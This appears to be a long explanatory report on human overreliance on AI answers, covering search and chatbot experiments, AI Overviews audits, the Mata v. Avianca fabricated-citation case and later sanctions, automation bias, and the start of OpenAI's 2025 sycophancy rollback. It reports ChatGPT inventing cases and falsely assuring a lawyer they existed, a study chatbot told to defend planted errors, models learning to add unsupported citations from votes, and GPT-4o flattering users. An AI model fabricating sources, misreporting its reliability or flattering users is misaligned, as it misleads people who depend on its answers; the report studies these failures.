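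Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for the health benefits of caffeine or for its risks. On a seven-point scale, those who searched for benefits afterwards rated caffeine's effects at 5.06 on average, and those who searched for risks rated them at 3.51. People who searched for both gave an average rating of 4.43. The researchers also showed 251 people identical balanced results but told them the results came from different search terms. Their beliefs did not differ by the search term they were given, which indicates that the results, rather than the wording alone, had changed minds in the main experiment.

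The effect extended to a small real decision. Among 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

Chatbots produced the same pattern. In one study, 774 people each read ChatGPT's reply to a one-sided query. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, people who read replies to opposite queries ended up with beliefs about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes avoided the problem by rewriting the query, such as from "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the effect reappeared when people asked it about caffeine.

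Narrow searching only partly explains why beliefs persist. When 751 people researched caffeine, those who started one point apart ended about 0.64 points apart after using their own search terms. The gap was still 0.55 points when everyone searched for both benefits and risks.

### Earlier evidence from conversational search

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that a chat interface can make people's queries more one-sided. They asked 115 US adults to research a disputed policy, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay. One group used a search engine that listed articles. The other two used a GPT-4 chatbot, one with links to its sources and one without. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, which covered both sides about equally.

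For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. The difference averaged 1.46 percentage points with the search engine, 15.00 with the plain chatbot and 16.15 with the chatbot that gave links. People wrote longer and more opinionated messages to the chatbots, perhaps because chatting felt more like talking to someone.

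The participants' opinions did not measurably change after three or four queries, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. The groups differed when participants read two new articles, one for each side, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Search engine users favoured the article on their own side by 0.80 points, and users of the two chatbots favoured it by 1.79 and 1.89 points.

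In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave another 148 people chatbots that were biased for or against their views. With a chatbot that agreed with them, the difference in queries rose to 42.92 points, compared with 15.57 for a neutral one. This looks like a conversation loop in which agreeable replies lead to more one-sided questions. A chatbot that disagreed with its users did not reliably break the loop, and the difference was still 12.33 points.

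### How accurate Overviews are, and how many people check

For the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. By February 2026, about nine in ten answers were correct. But according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers. In October, before Google upgraded the model, that figure was 37%. The Decoder reports that Google said the study had "serious holes".

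Xu and colleagues found that 58% of Overviews had at least one claim that the cited pages did not support, which is close to Oumi's estimate of about half. The rate for individual claims was much lower, because an Overview contains about 13 claims on average. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% were unsupported. That figure falls to about 5.3% on the generous assumption that social media posts and videos, which they could not check, supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them.

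These audits provide little evidence about false premises. Oumi used a standard set of factual questions, and Xu and colleagues checked whether Overviews matched their sources. An Overview can match its sources and still mislead if the sources share the user's mistake.

A reader could catch some errors by opening the links, since a cited page contradicted the Overview for 2.7% of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked. But a randomised field experiment that they cite found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%, with no gain in satisfaction. The lost clicks were apparently not just careless ones, as *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that people who clicked spent about as long on the sites whether or not Overviews were shown. *Research Shows Google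 AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found a similar loss of clicks in AI Mode, another of Google's AI search products.

### Correcting the premise or broadening the search

One remedy is for the model to correct the premise, for example by telling the user that "you can't lick a badger twice" does not seem to be an established saying. The harm from this falls mainly on people whose premise was true, who are the majority. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that benchmarks understate this harm because they include too many false premises, and reports that weak premise-checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

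Suppose 5 of every 100 questions contain a false premise, and a checker catches 4 of them but also wrongly disputes 5% of the other 95, or about 5 questions. More than half of its corrections would then be mistaken, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

The other remedy is to broaden the search, which does not require the system to decide who is right. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots and had 793 people ask how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot gave the most relevant answer and the other gave a balanced answer of similar length. People who used the balanced one ended with more positive beliefs about ageing (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. The researchers did not score these beliefs against a correct answer, so the study shows that broader answers change beliefs, but not that they make them more accurate.

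Asking users to broaden their own thinking was less effective. A second search made no detectable difference in a small study of 130 people. The gap between the two caffeine groups fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 when people first considered what the opposite search might have shown them.

Broadening search results also has drawbacks. In Leung and Urminsky's example, someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours does not need its height. For a question such as where Barack Obama was born, broader results could expose people to false claims they would otherwise have missed. Broadening can also leave a false premise uncorrected, since more pages about badgers would not show that the saying is new.

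It therefore makes sense to correct a premise when a reliable source can settle it and to broaden the search when the evidence is mixed. In some cases, either works. If Mara had searched for why reheating makes leftover rice safe, a correction would have helped her, and so would results for "leftover rice safety", which would probably have mentioned the toxin.

Leung and Urminsky also asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, and 84% were interested. A button would spare people extra material they don't want, but those who do not realise that their search is one-sided have little reason to press it.

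## Experiments that change how an answer is presented

An AI Overview shows an answer, supporting details and links together, so it is hard to tell which of these makes people believe the answer. Experimenters can separate the effects of these features by showing people the same answer in different forms. If the experimenters include both right and wrong answers, they can also test whether a feature helps people tell the two apart or only changes how much people trust all the answers.

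### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They felt about as confident in the wrong answers they agreed with (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as in the right ones (5.97).

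The participants then repeated the questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 attempts, they gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8, so questioning the chatbot seems to have reassured people more often than it corrected them.

Checking sources was more useful. Participants overcame a wrong answer 11 times across both rounds, and in 7 of those cases they had looked at sources. One person accepted ChatGPT's figure for the grains of rice on the last square of a Go board, and noticed only after checking sources that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. Others became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

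The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Theta gave each person one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats: a bare answer, an answer with a one-paragraph explanation, an answer with three links, and an answer with both. ChatGPT had written the explanations, one version arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to search elsewhere.

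| What Theta showed | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 25.6% |

The low figures for wrong answers partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. When Theta gave answers without explanations or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. People agreed with Theta's right answers more often than with its wrong ones only when it gave sources.

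An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing because a language model can argue fluently for wrong answers as well as right ones. Participants who saw explanations without sources rated Theta's justification at 5.52 out of 7 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Few of them knew the answers beforehand, so they had little basis for checking the arguments. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who do not examine an explanation closely judge it by its fluency and apparent expertise. The explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

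Sources alone helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. But people accepted right answers more often when they saw both explanations and sources, so the best format depends on how often a system is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and at that rate sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, 52.6%. If a system were right 90% of the time and people responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would be 74.2% with both explanations and sources and 69.2% with sources alone. The two formats give equal accuracy when the system is right about 57% of the time. Even above that rate, sources alone could be the better choice where believing a wrong answer does much more harm than doubting a right one.

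Compared with bare answers, sources also added about 11 seconds to each question when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. Over 100 answers, ten of them wrong, that would add about 22 minutes. With sources, people would get six or seven more questions right, but only one of these would come from rejecting a wrong answer.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were good and helped people who checked them, but poor links could make an answer seem more credible without providing that help.

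Errors that contradict a source are also easy to miss. In a pilot before their experiment on clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues had 21 people each judge two recommendations. One broke a stated requirement, and the other misreported its source. Six people noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the misreported source.

Contradictions within an answer may be easier to spot, because the reader does not have to open anything. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time after a contradictory explanation and 16.7% after a consistent one. However, the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Kim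 and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions. As models improve, their wrong explanations will probably contain fewer contradictions, which would make wrong answers harder to recognise.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Another way to warn people is to have the system express uncertainty. In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI system. The other three also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half of them were correct.

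One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems...").

| Group | Participants correct when the system was right | Participants correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% |
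| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Personal doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Personal doubt raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The rise with impersonal doubt, to 67.9%, was not statistically significant. The breakdown in the table was exploratory, but it suggests that the gain came from people rejecting more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. People without the system still did slightly better overall (74.2%) and took about 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for people who saw plain answers. The system was wrong half the time, so this comparison is weak evidence about more accurate systems.

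The personal wording did not make people significantly slower, but it made them less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, willingness was 3.25 with plain answers, 2.91 with personal doubt and 3.36 with impersonal doubt. A company that chose its wording to keep customers would therefore have reason to prefer the impersonal version, even though it protected them less.

The researchers added doubt at random, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers were wrong. Impersonal doubt raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the answer was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the answer was right. A few expressions of personal doubt seem to have made people more careful with all the answers. People in that group correctly rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that carried no expression of doubt, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw only plain answers.

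Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Such phrases help only if the system uses the doubtful ones mostly when it is likely to be wrong.

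Models often have information about how reliable their answers are, but much of it does not reach the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, the three models they tested were more confident in the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

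The researchers then had the models write versions of each explanation that expressed low, medium or high certainty. To simulate a system that matches its wording to its confidence, they analysed only the cases in which the two happened to agree. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Yet this did not improve people's answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the questions without the model, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people only if they have another way to find the right one. The participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment could search the web, which may be why expressions of doubt improved their answers.

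### Longer answers and more citations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them judge whether it was correct. On the same pairwise measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

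The evidence on citations is less consistent. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who put their own questions to two anonymous AI search systems and picked the better reply. Replies with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their statistical model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On the usual reading, one standard deviation more of either kind would raise a reply's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 57%.

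These voters apparently rewarded citations without checking them. Some of the irrelevant citations were hard to recognise, because the page was on a related topic or the claim differed only slightly from what the page said. The evidence is correlational, and replies with many citations may have been better in other ways. But if developers train models on votes like these, an irrelevant citation could earn almost as much reward as a supporting one, and models would learn to add links whether or not they support the text.

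Researchers who judge answers about science seem to have different tastes. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who had access to the cited sources. With the length and content of the replies held constant, one standard deviation more citations made a reply 3.5 percentage points less likely to be preferred, while spreading the citations over a wider range of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. A smaller set of 169 comparisons, by people who had doctorates or were working towards them, showed the same pattern. These judges also marked down replies whose citations did not match the reference list, a flaw readers can see without opening a source.

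People do not always prefer answers with more citations. The two studies' results may differ because of the judges' expertise, the kind of question or the statistical controls. Hou and colleagues did not check whether the citations supported the claims, so their results do not show that experts notice when citations fail to support a claim.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

A designer can also change what people have to do before accepting an answer, without changing the answer itself. Cognitive forcing interrupts people to make them think for themselves, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the system's. The technique began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

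Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people tended to trust and like a system less when its design improved their performance. People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, also benefited disproportionately. Forcing may therefore do least for people who dislike checking, who probably need the most help.

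Researchers have since looked for ways to keep the benefit while reducing the annoyance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

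The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company choosing between them based on user feedback would probably have picked the less effective one. Combining the two exercises may have been ineffective or even harmful.

What people are asked to think about seems to matter more than whether they do some work before seeing the answer. Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions also came before the answer, but they were about the user's own preferences, and they made people less careful. The question about assumptions pointed people towards possible weaknesses in the system's plan.

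Too many interruptions can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can start to ignore warnings that appear too often. This is a reason to interrupt people only when they seem to be relying on a system too much.

### Detecting overreliance from behaviour

An interface that interrupts selectively needs some sign that a person has stopped checking answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people. The participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as wrong admission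 prices, and to defend them if anyone objected, and they measured overreliance by how much these errors affected people's final work.

Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers compared the groups with the overreliance scores. Five patterns stood out:

- In trip planning, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
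- Spending time reading the task near the start was associated with low overreliance, and never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- When ranking equipment, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item. Those with low overreliance read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- People with high overreliance scrolled quickly to obvious places on the page and moved large blocks of text, while the others made small corrections to particular words and sentences.
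- Nine people paused for a long time and then typed and revised a question to the chatbot. They seemed to suspect a mistake, but ended up with high overreliance anyway.

The last pattern is the most worrying, because these people were trying to check. One participant asked the chatbot for its results, explained the points of disagreement and reported that "it convinced me". The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, so it may have been less likely to concede a mistake than an ordinary one. But in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, ChatGPT had no such instructions, and follow-up questions still rarely changed anyone's answer. People who doubt a chatbot's answer therefore need to check it against another source.

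Liu and colleagues propose a response to each pattern. If someone repeatedly pastes text, the interface could highlight the names and numbers in it and look for supporting evidence. If someone keeps asking similar questions, it could suggest a web search or other references. If someone pastes large blocks without reading them, it could limit how fast they can scroll. Liu and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

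Using these patterns as warning signs is also a problem because the chatbot gave misleading information in every task, so anyone who relied on it heavily was bound to look overreliant. Someone who quickly pastes a correct answer may behave the same way. The 15-minute limit on each task could also have made people hurry. Before an interface interrupts people who show these patterns, its designers would need to repeat the study with a chatbot that is usually right and measure how often the interface would interrupt people who had good reason to trust the chatbot.

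## Lawyers who filed cases invented by a chatbot

The people in these experiments had no professional duty to check what a system told them, but lawyers do. Lawyers who sign a filing in a US federal court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. But since 2023, lawyers have filed hundreds of documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. The first incident to attract wide attention was in *Mata v. Avianca*. The judge's order quotes much of what the lawyer typed and what he later said he had believed.

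### What happened in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the time limit.

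Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". According to Judge P. Kevin Castel in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country's laws, then stated, without citing any cases, that bankruptcy does pause the time limit. When Schwartz asked for "specific holdings in federal cases" and then for more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

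Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had reviewed its style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of them. The judge could not find several either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca submitted them under oath.

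Anyone who read the excerpts closely would have noticed problems. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese about being refused a seat on an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the leading legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before the cases reached the court. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. If the later account is true, the assurances did not cause the filing.

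Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. Because the court had raised the matter itself, it could punish the lawyers only for bad faith, not for careless research. Castel found bad faith partly in what they did after the warnings. Schwartz had looked for Varghese, failed to find it and kept quiet, while LoDuca had falsely claimed to be on holiday to get more time. Castel also faulted LoDuca for signing the original filing without making any inquiry.

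### What the user, the interface and the model contributed

Schwartz wrote his prompts as if courts had already accepted his argument. Lawyers often search for cases that favour their client, and this is fairly safe in an ordinary database, which returns nothing if no such case exists. ChatGPT produced text that looked like a case whether or not one existed. It invented the cases and later falsely assured him that they were real.

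The interface made the mistake easier to miss. ChatGPT was not searching a database of cases, but it answered legal questions with citations in a text box, so it looked much like a tool that was. The answers also contained case names, judges from the right courts and detailed facts, which Schwartz described as signs of reliability. His firm contributed too. He called ChatGPT his "last resort" after the firm's research service proved inadequate.

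Changing any of these might have prevented Schwartz's false belief, but the belief does not fully explain what he did. He testified that when he could not find a case, he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." He claimed that he still could not imagine the cases were fake after Avianca and the court had failed to find them. Castel rejected this claim and thought that Schwartz was by then avoiding the truth. The filing also depended on LoDuca, who could have stopped it by trying to read one of the invented cases.

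### How many filings have followed

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that publicity about the case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By then the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin was keeping a database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

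The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the October version and found cases from dozens of countries, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the US cases, 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list of confirmed and suspected cases reached 100 in October.

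The yearly totals for US lawyers were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These figures do not measure how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because more lawyers now use it, courts may have become better at noticing, and nobody knows how many invented citations have gone unnoticed.

The mistakes have also become harder to spot. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod listed 16 invented quotations in one brief, nearly all attributed to real cases. The brief appealed sanctions against another lawyer at the same firm, whom a lower court had accused of failing to investigate a client's claims. The federal appeals court fined the lawyer who wrote the brief $2,500 and said the problem was "getting worse—not better."

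The most detailed ruling of the year is the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026), an immigration case. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's briefs, and the lawyers who reviewed them did not normally check the citations. One brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not point this out in their reply. When one of the firm's lawyers discovered the errors, the firm called them typing mistakes and substituted real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support its claims. The firm had banned generative AI, but its lawyers eventually conceded that the writers had probably used it.

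The court fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months, as the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports. Like Castel, it considered the concealment worse than the original error, and said prompt disclosure might have led to a lighter penalty.

Other judges have held more people responsible. In April, a California judge fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026). In June, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that she also barred two of the lawyers from her district for two years.

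### Why people with a duty to check do not check

Research on automation bias began long before chatbots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students operate a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced important events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and students could catch its errors by checking the gauges, which were always right.

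When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The researchers called the students' missed responses omission errors and their mistaken actions commission errors. Schwartz made an error similar to the second kind when he cited Varghese after failing to find it.

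Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They also described a related problem, complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. It occurs mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

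In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two people working together did no better than one person alone, which may help explain why a second lawyer provides so little protection. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague he had known for more than 25 years, much as Schwartz relied on ChatGPT.

Complacency also means that a better tool may bring less benefit than expected. Suppose a chatbot invents 20 of every 100 citations and a wary lawyer catches 90% of the invented ones, so two reach the court. If a newer chatbot invents only 2 in 100, but the lawyer has come to trust it and catches only 20% of them, an average of 1.6 reach the court. The number of invented citations in filings falls by only a fifth, even though the chatbot invents a tenth as many.

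Cockpit experiments are an imperfect guide to legal work because a pilot has to watch several things at once, while a lawyer usually has days to look up a case. Medical research with language models is a closer comparison. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

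Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult advice from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors saw the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice for three of the six cases. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

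That average includes three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained doctors, so the training may have helped. But the wrong advice still lowered the doctors' scores, even though they knew far more medicine than the members of the public in Bean's trial.

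### The rule that whoever signs is responsible

American courts have mostly responded by enforcing an existing rule. As the Ninth Circuit explains it, a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whether it came from a chatbot, an assistant or the lawyer's own imagination. The person who signs must read the cited case and make sure that it supports the argument, not just check that it exists.

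This rule is clear because a court does not have to work out who used which tool or why the model made the mistake. It will also still apply when the technology changes. The court that decided *Fletcher* had considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea after receiving 13 public comments, many of which argued that existing rules were sufficient.

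The rule also places the duty on someone who can carry it out. A lawyer knows how to read a case, is paid to do so and can often look it up for free. Checking that a case exists before filing takes much less work than having the opposing lawyers and the judge search for one that does not. The signer is therefore not simply a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control.

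Accountability can also make people more careful. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But in a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often, though they may simply have been more careful people.

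The main objection is that the filings have continued despite the penalties. There might have been more cases without the penalties, so the rising count does not prove that they have no effect. But the penalties are often mild. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 (median $3,000) and a professional sanction in 116.

A lawyer who cares only about money might find it cheaper not to check the cited cases. Suppose that reading them takes four hours and costs $1,200 of the lawyer's time. If the only risk is a $3,000 fine, checking saves money only when the chance of a fine is above 40%. In reality, lawyers also risk suspension and a damaged reputation, but those who trust the tool don't expect any of this to happen, so larger fines do little to deter them.

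People without lawyers also certify what they sign, but much of the reasoning behind the rule does not apply to them. They have no legal training, may not know where to look up a case, and cannot pay someone else to check. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who called it "a scandal" that AI tools had failed so many of them. Clients can also suffer for their lawyers' mistakes. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations.

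### What legal research tools could check

Software can check some citations automatically. The simplest check is whether the name and reference match a real case. This check would have exposed "Varghese" immediately, because the volume and page given for it belong to a different decision. Software can also check whether a quotation appears in the case cited, which would have caught most of the invented quotations in *Fletcher*.

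Charlotin has built such a checker and runs it on some of the filings in the database. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin reports that the checker found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations of real cases. Chatbot developers could run such a check before showing an answer, and courts could run one on every filing. A check by the court would also help people without lawyers, who may not know that their filings need checking.

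Checking whether a real case supports the claim attached to it is much harder than checking whether the case exists. The Ninth Circuit cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which AI research tools from Westlaw and Lexis gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions in 2024. Newer versions may do better. Some companies count only invented cases as hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues point out that under this definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. In an April 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's AI assistant, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

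Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law. A checker that examined only quotations would then have missed these statements.

An automatic citation check could make lawyers less careful. A green tick beside a citation might mean only that the case exists, but a hurried lawyer could take it to mean that the argument is sound. A safer design might open the relevant passage next to the sentence that relies on it, so that the lawyer can check it in seconds. Researchers could compare the two designs by giving lawyers briefs in which every case is real but some don't support the argument, and counting how many of those each group catches.

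## The 2025 ChatGPT update that learned from users' approval

Steven Schwartz's prompts influenced only the answers ChatGPT gave him. Users can also influence the answers other people get, because developers train new versions of a model on people's ratings of earlier ones. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. In both of its published accounts of the failure, OpenAI gave a role to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

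### How the update reached the public

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, and OpenAI uses several reward signals to score whether the replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

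The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

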